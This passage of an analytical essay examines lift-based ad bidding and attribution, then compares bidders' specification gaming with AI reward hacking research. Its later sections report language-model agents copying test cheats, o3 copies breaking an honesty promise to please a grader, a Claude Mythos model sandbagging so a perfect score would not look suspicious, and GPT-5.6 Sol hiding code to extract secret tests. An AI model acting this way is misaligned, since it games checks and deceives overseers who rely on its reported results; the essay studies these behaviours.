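The lift-based bidder and the bidder that used p1 received equal credit in this test, because each advertiser paid a fixed price per attributed conversion and both bidders used up the same budget. Each bidder got credit for 50 conversions for advertiser 1, for instance, and 500 for advertiser 5. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* describes the bidder that used p1 as receiving more credit, but the published results don't show that. The platform paid about 9% more for ads in total when it used the lift-based bidder.

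Xu and colleagues prove that this should happen when the two bidders compete only with each other in a second-price auction. Suppose one bids α·p1 and the other bids in proportion to lift. When the lift-based bidder wins, it pays α·p1, which is α per attributed conversion. When the other bidder wins, it pays the lift-based bid, which must be below α·p1, so it pays less than α per attributed conversion.

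The platform got credit for 1,070 conversions under each bidder. Under the lift-based bidder, that was equal to less than a third of the extra conversions in the test. The two counts are only roughly comparable, since a tracking tag can record the same person more than once, but they suggest that the platform got credit for little of the benefit it produced.

The paper's remedy is to credit the platform with a share (p1 − p0)/p1 of each conversion. If the advertiser pays an amount A for full credit, the platform's expected income from showing an ad becomes

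A · p1 · (p1 − p0)/p1 = A · (p1 − p0),

so the lift-based bid is also the most profitable one. Someone then has to estimate p0, and the platform earns more if the estimate is too low.

*Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2020) reports a live comparison in which the lift-based bidder bid roughly a tenth as much as a conventional bidder and paid 24–30% as much for each impression and each conversion. These results probably differ from Yahoo's because Yahoo raised its lift-based bids until they could compete. The lower cost per conversion doesn't show that the ads caused more sales.

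### Netflix's randomized bids

Lewis and Wong (2018), in *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, deal with the lack of randomization in the training data by having the bidder run experiments all the time. Their method, developed at Netflix, has four main steps:

1. The software works out what it would like to bid for each opportunity, then withholds some of those bids at random.
2. It records which bids won and who converted later, including people for whom it withheld a bid.
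3. It estimates the effect of an ad from the differences that the random withholding created, and lets the effect vary with features such as country and ad size.
4. It bids the profit margin times the value of a conversion times the estimated effect.

The third step uses instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies on a random factor that affects purchases only by changing who sees an ad. Suppose the software has 100,000 opportunities to bid, each for a different person, and bids on a randomly chosen 50,000. It wins 40% of those auctions, so it shows 20,000 ads. If 1,100 people in the group it bid on convert and 1,000 in the other group do, the 20,000 ads produced the extra 100 conversions. Each ad therefore raised the chance of a conversion by 0.005 on average.

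Comparing auctions won with auctions lost would be less reliable, because rivals' bids affect who sees the ads.

If a conversion earns $20 in profit ($50 at a 40% margin) and the ad raises the probability of a conversion from a baseline of 0.02 to 0.025 (p1), the software should bid 10 cents, which is the 0.005 increase times $20. A bidder that used p1 would offer 50 cents for the same ad. In a first-price auction, 10 cents is the most worth paying, and the bidder should offer somewhat less.

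An advertiser that can't build such a bidder could still use the estimates. The ads caused 0.005/0.025, or 20%, of conversions, so the advertiser could report each conversion to an outside auto-bidder as a fifth of a conversion. If it uses a separate share for each kind of person and ad, software built to maximize attributed conversions will maximize the estimated number of conversions caused by the ads.

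Lewis and Wong also warn about feedback between ads and purchases. Many systems stop showing ads to people who have just bought something. In hourly data, buyers would then seem to have seen fewer ads, as if ads discouraged purchases. The Netflix method uses the exact time of each event to avoid this error.

The bidder also has to keep experimenting. Lewis and Wong suggest estimating the ads' effects 10 or 20 times on reweighted versions of the data and picking one set of estimates at random for each bid. The software then experiments most with the ads whose effects are most uncertain, because their estimates, and therefore their bids, vary most.

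### Blending causal and predictive estimates

Estimates from random withholding are unbiased in large samples but noisier than those from ordinary predictive models, which can be badly biased. Lewis and Wong's Hausman Causal Correction combines the two. They start with the predictive model and use the randomized bids to estimate a correction to its ad effects. They then shrink that correction towards zero, choosing the amount of shrinkage by testing on held-out data.

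For a single ad effect, the result is

blended = predictive + w·(causal − predictive),

where w is between 0 and 1. If the predictive estimate has a known bias b and the causal one has a standard error σ, the value of w that minimizes the expected squared error is roughly b²/(b² + σ²). Lewis and Wong don't know b in advance, which is why they test on left-out data, but the formula shows how the method behaves.

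Suppose the predictive model estimates the effect in the earlier example at 0.015, three times the true value. With all 100,000 opportunities, the causal estimate of 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.0023, so w is about 0.95 and the blended estimate is about 0.0055. With only 1,000 opportunities, the standard error is about 0.023 and w falls to 0.16. Even if the causal estimate were exactly right, the blended estimate would be 0.0134, and the software would bid 27 cents for an ad worth 10 cents.

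With little data, the bidder mostly follows the model it was meant to correct. This could be a lasting problem for small advertisers and unusual kinds of ads.

The published evidence for the correction is a simulation with sample sizes of 4,000, 43,344 and 400,000. As the sample grew, the blended estimates moved from the biased answer towards the causal one, as intended. Lewis and Wong report no results from live auctions, so the paper doesn't show how much an advertiser would gain.

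### Meta's incremental attribution setting

*Incremental Attribution Explained* (Loomer, 2025) reports that Meta announced its incremental attribution setting in the fall of 2024 and rolled it out the following spring. The setting uses models to predict which conversions the ads caused, and advertisers who turn it on aim their ads at those conversions instead of all attributed ones.

Advertisers don't need a control group for each new campaign. Meta's vice president of product management, Fred Leach, said the system had learned from thousands of past campaigns, according to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*. Gordon and colleagues add that the system uses a large set of earlier randomized experiments, much as their own model does. Neither account explains how the system gets from the average effect of a campaign to a prediction for one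 person, which it needs to choose who sees an ad.

Meta has published three different figures for the gain in incremental conversions. The Keyword's *Meta will offer a new ad delivery model* reported an average gain of 20% in early tests. By the worldwide release in June 2025, the figure was 46%. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said that the latest version brought in 24% more incremental conversions than the standard setting.

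The figures probably cover different versions and advertisers, so they don't show a trend. Meta gave no margins of error and didn't say how it counted the incremental conversions. The gains are good evidence if it used holdout tests, but if it used the predictions of the model it was evaluating, errors in those predictions could look like gains.

Li also said that the product had reached an annual rate of several billion dollars within seven months. Meta's ad revenue for the quarter was $58.1 billion, or about $232 billion a year, so even $10 billion a year would have been only about 4% of the total.

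### Outside tests of Meta's setting

Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) provides the best outside evidence. It compares returns under the incremental and standard settings, using Haus' own experiments rather than Meta's reports. A ratio of incremental to standard returns above 1 means the incremental setting brought in more extra sales per dollar.

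| | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All brands | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 80% interval, all brands | 0.58 to 1.10 | 1.11 to 1.43 |
| Brands that sell only directly to customers | 0.94 | 1.38 |
| Brands that also sell through other channels | 0.76 | 1.02 |

The later result is fairly encouraging because its interval still excludes 1 when converted to the usual 95% (roughly 1.04 to 1.53). The earlier result was too uncertain to show that the incremental setting was worse, so the evidence for the apparent reversal is weaker than either headline suggests. By the same calculation, a change this large would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

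Part of the improvement also comes from a change in the mix of brands that ran tests. If the overall ratios are weighted averages of the two groups, brands that sell only directly made up about a quarter of the first period and 70% of the second. With the first period's mix, the later ratio would have been about 1.10. Haus cautions that the mix changed. Some of its comparisons also compare a brand's results under one setting with tests of the other setting from a different time, when demand may have differed.

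Seer Interactive's *We tested Meta's new incremental attribution setting on $1M in ad spend* is weaker evidence. The agency compared Meta's figures with those from Google Analytics and took this to mean that 67% of conversions were incremental. But Google Analytics assigns credit by its own rules, so it can't show what would have happened without the ads.

### Why such bidders are uncommon

Much new research on auto-bidding still judges success by measures other than sales caused by the ad. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) evaluates a bidder on revenue, clicks and cost per click. *LangBP* (2026) describes a system in which a small language model sets each campaign's strategy every hour and another model adjusts the campaign's bids every ten minutes. In a week-long test on a shopping platform, clicks rose by 2.59% and the value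 of sales credited to ads by 3.34%, while ad spending rose by 1.86%. The system met its stated targets better, but these results don't show how many sales the ads caused.

One reason is that the small effects of ads are so hard to measure, as Lewis and Rao argued in a 2015 paper. If spending has a standard deviation of σ, the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the 5% significance level, is about

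n = 15.7 · (σ/d)².

In the earlier retail example from Yahoo, σ is $75 and d is $0.35, so n is about 720,000. Showing that the ad pays for itself takes far more people. At a cost of 14 cents per person and a 50% profit margin, the ad breaks even at 28 cents of extra sales, so the test has to distinguish 35 cents from 28. That 7-cent difference is a fifth of d, so the test needs 25 times as many people, or about 18 million per group.

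A bidder also needs separate estimates for different people and ads. With 50 audience types, detecting an average effect of 35 cents in each would take 72 million people. The bidder doesn't need that much certainty for every decision, and it can combine evidence from many campaigns, as Meta does. But an advertiser on its own will rarely have enough data. Gordon and colleagues kept only experiments with at least a million people in the test group and at least 5,000 conversions for each outcome they studied.

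Withholding ads also costs money. In the retail example, the ad costs 14 cents per person and earns 17.5 cents of profit before that cost, so withholding it from a control group of 720,000 people loses the advertiser about $25,000 in profit. The company selling the ads would lose about $100,000 of revenue from this advertiser, though it could recover much of that by selling the space to someone else. If the ads were losing money, the advertiser would gain by withholding them, but the seller would still lose revenue from that advertiser.

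The way ad buyers are paid is another obstacle to lift-based bidding. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) points out that billing by results rewards an ad buyer for finding people who would convert anyway. An agency that switched to lift-based bidding might report fewer attributed conversions even while its client's sales rose. Lewis and Wong note that most advertisers don't employ scientists to run large experiments and instead use the standard tools of ad technology companies, which optimize for what those companies can track.

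Google advises advertisers who want incremental conversions to try data-driven attribution, because campaigns that use it have been associated with higher lift. But this could also be because advertisers who choose data-driven attribution run better campaigns.

### Predicted lift is also a proxy

A lift-based bidder maximizes predicted incremental conversions, so it will favor people whose predicted lift is too high. An error that looks small across the population can then affect most of what the bidder buys.

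Suppose a model predicts how much an ad will raise each of 10,000 people's chances of making a purchase. For 9,000 of them, it correctly predicts an increase of 2 percentage points. The other 1,000 are regular customers, for whom it predicts 5 points when the true increase is 0.2. If everyone saw the ad, the model would predict 230 extra purchases and the ads would cause 182, an overstatement of 26%. But if the advertiser can afford only 1,000 ads at the same price each, the bidder will pick the regular customers. The model would predict 50 extra purchases from those ads, but they would cause only two. Showing the ads to 1,000 of the other people would cause 20.

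A prediction's inputs can cause this kind of error. Last-click conversions are among the most useful inputs to Gordon and colleagues' model. A bidder that directly maximized such a prediction could raise it by getting more last-click conversions, including from people who would have bought anyway. Gordon and colleagues propose their model for measurement, not bidding. Meta hasn't said publicly how its setting guards against this problem.

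Their model is less accurate for kinds of advertisers that it wasn't trained on. For travel companies, R² fell from 0.81 to 0.56 when the training data included no travel campaigns. The model did especially badly on small advertisers. Its R² for them was 0.30 when it was trained only on medium and large advertisers, compared with 0.86 when it had learned from other small ones. These figures are rough because only 55 experiments came from small advertisers. Yet small advertisers may depend most on such predictions, because they have the most trouble running their own tests.

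The company making the prediction often sells the ads too, so it has more commercial reason to find and fix errors that make its ads look weak than errors that make them look strong.

Even a correct estimate of lift can leave out part of what a business wants. *CanniUplift* (2026), a paper on distributing incentives and marketing budgets in online shopping, deals with extra sales that one seller gains at the expense of others on the same platform. In a week-long live test in October 2025, a model that corrected for this cut marketing costs by 2.45% and raised the platform's extra sales by 4.08%.

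*Multi-channel Uplift Policy Learning* (2026) reports a 14-day test of a system that sets budgets using predicted effects. Orders rose by 3.5%, but the total value of sales fell by 2.6%, so the average order value fell by about 6%. The company may still have made more profit, since its profit margin rose. However, the estimated fall in costs lies outside its own confidence interval, so some of the published figures are inconsistent.

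### What periodic holdout tests would catch

A holdout test on the people the bidder currently chooses could catch the error about regular customers. Suppose 30% of them buy without an ad, and the test puts 10,000 in each group. The model predicts 500 extra purchases, but the ads actually cause about 20. Chance typically shifts the difference in purchases between the groups by about 65, so the test would almost certainly expose the error. With 500 people per group, the model would predict 25 extra purchases and chance would typically shift the difference by about 14, so the result could easily be unclear.

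The advertiser should keep some tests out of the model's training data to serve as an independent check. It also needs to repeat them, because the bidder's choices and customers' habits change.

A test of a whole campaign can still miss errors that cancel out. The model might overestimate the ad's effect on regular customers and underestimate it on new ones, getting the total right but spending money on the wrong people. Testing the groups separately would reveal this, but each test would need a large sample. No experiment can check a prediction for one person. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026), which describes a live recommendation system with tens of millions of users, cites recent theoretical work on how hard it is to validate causal models even with experimental data.

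The test's measurements can also be wrong. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed a bug that had affected its conversion metrics for about a year. The bug did not affect Gordon and colleagues' data because the data came from an earlier point in the system. An advertiser can rely less on the platform's counts by running a geo experiment with its own sales records. Meta recommends combining experiments with attribution and statistical models of sales, according to PPC Land's *Meta's suite of truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact* (2025).

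Testing a lift-based bidder against a group that sees no ads shows whether the bidder causes sales, but not whether it causes more than a conventional bidder would. Yahoo could measure both because its test ran the two bidders side by side, with equal budgets, and kept a third group that saw no ads.

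## Does a bidder that buys credit count as exploiting its measurement?

In Yahoo's live test, two bidders earned the same credit, but one caused 2.6 times as many extra conversions as the other. Whether the weaker bidder was exploiting its measurement depends on what exploiting means. If it means scoring well without producing the result the score is meant to measure, then a bidder that fills its quota with brand clicks that add no sales is exploiting its measurement. If it means learning from feedback to seek out such clicks, there is a plausible mechanism and some offline evidence, but no live demonstration. No published experiment appears to have found a bidder interfering with the count itself.

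### Gaming, hacking and tampering

AI researchers have several overlapping names for this kind of failure. The broadest is specification gaming, which *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes as following an instruction literally while missing its intent.

The term "reward hacking" usually applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models that learn to cheat at tasks during training, and notes that recent frontier models still reward hack. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) applies it to any agent that earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading, whether or not the agent is still in training.

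Tampering means changing the process that produces the score. A coding agent that rewrites a test file has tampered with the test, while one that writes a program to print the one answer the test expects has only exploited it. In advertising, buying a click from someone about to purchase would be exploiting the measurement, and sending the platform a false click time would be tampering with it.

Most of the bidders described so far predict conversions and put the prediction into a formula, so "specification gaming" is a better name for what they might be doing than "reward hacking". Specification gaming also doesn't require the system to know that it is falling short of the intended goal.

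### Which Goodhart effects fit attribution

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the four kinds of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. All four can arise in attribution, though the evidence for them varies.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is only imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. A bidder that ranks people by p1 makes a similar mistake, because p1 is the sum of the ad's effect, τ, and the baseline, p0. The best straight-line prediction of τ from p1 has a slope of

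(Var(τ) + Cov(p0, τ)) / Var(p1).

Suppose τ has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and p0 has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the two are unrelated, the slope is 1/101. Someone whose p1 is 10 points above average then has an expected effect only about 0.1 points above average, so ranking people by p1 is barely better than picking at random.

The ranking becomes harmful if people with a high baseline respond less to ads, as eBay's frequent buyers did. In this example, a correlation of −0.1 between p0 and τ is enough to reduce the slope to zero. At −0.5, someone whose p1 is 10 points above average has an expected effect about 0.4 points below average.

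In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. In advertising that difference is p0, and brand searchers are the extreme cases. The result applies only loosely here because p0 is a probability and can't exceed 1, but credit per dollar can still be very high when clicks are cheap.

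Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between proxy and goal changes at the extremes. Among people who have never bought from a shop, a high p1 may be a sign of interest that an ad could turn into a sale. A bidder with a limited budget starts with the people who have the highest p1. These people have just typed the shop's name, so their high p1 may have almost nothing to do with the ad.

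Causal Goodhart fits best because experiments have tested it directly. In this form of Goodhart's law, the proxy and the goal tend to rise together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. A shopper's intention to buy can produce both the click and the sale. When eBay switched off its non-brand ads in some areas, attributed sales there fell sharply while total sales barely changed.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party that gains by gaming the measure, such as a publisher that shows ads to certain buyers to attract higher bids, or a platform that delays its click reports. The advertiser's own bidder isn't an adversary in this sense, because it has no separate interest that the credit would serve. The evidence for adversarial effects in attribution is still mostly theoretical.

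*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount a high score by the amount that is probably error. But to do this, an advertiser needs to know how much of p1 is baseline, which usually takes an experiment.

### Four tests and the data they need

A gap between credit and effect doesn't show that a learning system found the gap. Four tests would help establish what a bidder is doing:

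1. Does the measure rise without the intended result?
2. Does the system's own learning shift its ads towards people with a high p0?
3. Do its bids change when the credit rule changes?
4. Does it act on the measuring process, for example by timing its ads to be the last ones seen?

Testing whether credit rises without sales requires counts of attributed and incremental conversions for the same campaign, with the ads on and off or under two different settings. eBay's test of its non-brand ads meets this standard. It shows that a bidder could exploit attributed sales, but not that software did so, because eBay's staff helped choose the keywords and the goal of reaching the top five places.

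To test the effect of learning, a platform could freeze one copy of a bidder and let another keep learning, then randomly assign users to the two copies for several weeks. Each copy would need its own holdout group of people it selected but who were not shown the ad. If learning pushes the bidder towards sales that would have happened anyway, the learning copy's holdout group should come to buy more often than the frozen copy's. Detecting a difference between purchase rates of 2% in the frozen copy's holdout group and 2.5% in the learning copy's would take about 14,000 people in each holdout group, which is feasible for a large campaign.

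No published study appears to have done this. Without a frozen copy, other changes could explain a rise in brand clicks. Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiment on Meta used part of this design, with one holdout group for ads aimed at purchases and another for ads aimed at clicks. Comparing purchases in the two holdout groups could show whether the purchase goal led Meta to people with a higher p0, but not whether continued learning did.

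The credit-rule test requires running the same bidding system under two credit rules, with users randomly assigned to one or the other. Criteo's first-click and last-click models come closest, but they bid in a replay of past auctions. Huang's live experiment isn't such a test either, because its bids didn't respond to credit.

A change in bids is also weak evidence by itself, because any model trained to predict a label will behave differently when the label changes, even if both labels serve the advertiser well. The test becomes informative when it also counts incremental conversions. If a new rule raises credit and changes the bids but brings in no more sales, the bidder is following the rule rather than the advertiser's interest.

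To test whether a bidder is acting on the measuring process, an analyst needs the time of every ad, click and purchase, preferably from a source independent of the platform. If the bidder has learned to time its ads to be last, they should cluster just before purchases under last-touch attribution but not under first-touch. Criteo's last-click model was poor at timing its ads this way, since it bid most just after a click.

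Timing an ad to be last would be a borderline case of tampering, since it changes who gets the credit but leaves every record accurate. Delaying a click report, by contrast, would make the record false. A typical bidder can't do that because it controls only its bids, so the fact that bidders don't tamper doesn't show that they wouldn't if they could.

### When better predictions bring fewer sales

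Better predictions of purchases can make the advertiser worse off. This weakens the defence that the bidder only predicts purchases and bids accordingly, as its owner asked.

Suppose 1,000 shoppers are available, of the same two kinds as in the earlier example: 100 brand searchers and 900 new shoppers. Every click costs the same, and the advertiser can afford 100 clicks. A sharper bidder can distinguish the two kinds of shopper, but a crude one can't, so it buys a random mix.

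| | Crude bidder | Sharper bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Brand searchers reached | 10 | 100 |
| New shoppers reached | 90 | 0 |
| Attributed conversions | 7.7 | 50 |
| Incremental conversions | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The bidder with perfect predictions gets more than six times the credit but brings in about half as many extra sales. The loss comes entirely from the choice of what to predict. On Meta, by contrast, optimizing for purchases brought most campaigns more extra customers than optimizing for clicks did. Whether predicted purchases are a good guide for bidding depends on who is available to see the ad.

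The defence that people chose the objective doesn't settle the matter, because people choose the objective in nearly every case of specification gaming. It matters more that people often choose the keywords too. If a marketing team tells its software to bid on the company's name, the team has found the cheap credit and the software only decides how much to bid. Performance Max is a stronger candidate for gaming because it picks the searches itself, although the advertiser could have excluded searches for its brand.

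The bidder also has no representation of what the advertiser wants. It works with a predicted probability, a price and a target, none of which represents extra sales. So it can't be knowingly disregarding the advertiser's wishes or deceiving the advertiser, but it could still be gaming its specification, because that doesn't require knowledge.

A better version of this objection compares the bidder to a thermostat mounted next to a stove. The thermostat keeps its reading at 20 degrees while the rest of the house is cold. Most people would say that someone had put the sensor in the wrong place, not that the thermostat was exploiting it.

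Unlike a thermostat, a bidder searches, comparing millions of opportunities and picking those with the cheapest credit. When new opportunities appear, it can learn from live results which ones yield cheap credit. It can find the cheap credit in brand searches without being programmed to look there or to represent why it is cheap. This is the best reason to say that a deployed bidder exploits its measurement, and not just that its target was badly chosen. It is also why the missing experiment on learning matters so much, since a bidder that applied a fixed list of keywords would be closer to the thermostat.

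### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

Researchers can change a language model's beliefs about how it is scored without changing the scoring itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to study reward-seeking. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its work) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

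Their method has three steps:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one behavior and another authority prefers the opposite. The other authority might be the model's users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
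3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behavior.

Let R(G, not D) be the rate of a behavior when the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and R(D, not G) the rate when the preferences are swapped. The basic measure is

R(G, not D) − R(D, not G),

which is positive if the model follows the grader. (For most comparisons they use log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

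The second authority is included because, in early trials, models that learned only one authority's preference often inferred that others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader could therefore have been trying to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. An early copy broke it 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

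On 14 sets of coding tasks, the copies also increasingly followed the grader's style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, which suggests that training had made the grader in particular more influential.

The late copy was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the large gap comes mainly from its becoming honest when it believed honesty was rewarded. The early copy became more honest under both sets of documents, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The finding may also not apply to all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

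The experiment resembles Criteo's comparison of credit rules, but Criteo's models bid differently because they had learned from different labels. The copies of o3 received no reward for changing their behavior. They had only read documents about what the grader would reward, and they applied that information to tasks the documents didn't cover. If Criteo had announced a move to first-click attribution, its models' bids would not have changed until the new labels arrived. So these bidders aren't reward-seekers by Højmark and colleagues' definition, even if they collect a lot of credit.

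### Cheating that spreads between agents

Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, Vaid's November 2026 study found that the agents readily copied one another's cheating. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could pass it only by writing code to fool it, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

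Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, labeled as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, agents saw no teammates' work. Of those who read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 who did not read this. As with a bidder, learning what counted as success was often enough to lead these agents to exploit the measure.

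Correcting the score should work better with a bidder than it did with Vaid's agents. When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Vaid suggests that agents learned from the record how to cheat successfully, as well as that cheating was allowed. A bidder that stopped receiving credit for brand clicks would lower its bids for them as it learned the new rate.

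Cheating also spread through 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The nearest equivalent in advertising is the data that Google's Smart Bidding shares between an advertiser's campaigns, though a bidder there can learn to buy credit without seeing another bidder do it.

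The spread had clear limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Among agents that went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. But when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The models' weights were fixed throughout, so the agents were responding to what they had just read, not to training. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they don't show how often cheating would begin unprompted in everyday use.

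### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Training could make reward-seeking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Varied training tasks may be one such pressure, because they could favor strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

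Suppose, for example, that a model makes 10,000 attempts during training. If they are all at one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task has 10,000 chances to improve. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, each such trick has only 10 chances. A habit of working out what the grader checks still has 10,000 chances, provided it carries over between tasks. If the habit also earns higher scores than the tricks, it should spread.

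An ad bidder gets almost none of this variety. It performs one task, its score always takes the same form, and it can't inspect the system that produces the score. If this reasoning is right, ad bidding is one of the least likely places for reward-seeking to develop, so its absence in bidders is only weak evidence that it's absent in models trained on thousands of different tasks.

### From bidders to capable agents

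The pressure towards whatever is scored also applies to agents more capable than bidders, because it comes from selecting actions by their score and doesn't require the system to understand anything. The advertising cases also suggest that a system can fall short for years while its owner's reports look excellent. eBay had skilled analysts and tens of millions of dollars at stake, yet ordinary regressions on its data made ads that lost money look highly profitable. Most of the companies on Bing that had little to gain from brand ads kept buying them after eBay's result was in the news.

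Bidders may also get around filters, as models can. Hu and colleagues warn that penalizing detected hacks during training can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect. Similarly, if an advertiser excludes brand searches from a campaign, the bidder could move its money to existing customers on Gmail, where credit may be the next cheapest. It would do this because the exclusion removed one source of cheap credit and left the others, not because it was trying to hide anything. No published test has measured how much money moves this way.

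Nothing in the advertising cases resembles deliberate concealment. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." To do that, a system has to model what an overseer will think, and a bidder models only what shoppers will do.

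A bidder can only name a price, but capable agents that have access to files and can run programs can do much more to interfere with how they are measured. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, copies of o3 from the training run searched for or read the grader in up to a third of cases. The evaluation organization METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests.

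It is less clear whether cheating generalizes. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to reward hack shifted its behavior towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. This suggests that learning to cheat can affect behavior well beyond the original tasks. Vaid's evidence is mixed. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat carried over to a new problem within one conversation but largely disappeared when a new agent took over. A bidder that has learned the value of brand clicks has no other kind of task where it could apply what it learned.

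The bidders therefore support the limited claim that a system can improve its score while doing less of what its owner wants, without anyone noticing. They are poor evidence about whether a capable agent would deceive its overseers or tamper with its grader. They are also easier to test than language models, because a bidder behaves the same way whether or not an experiment is under way. Højmark and colleagues found that language models sometimes recognize a test of reward-seeking. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and submitted the code the user would have preferred.
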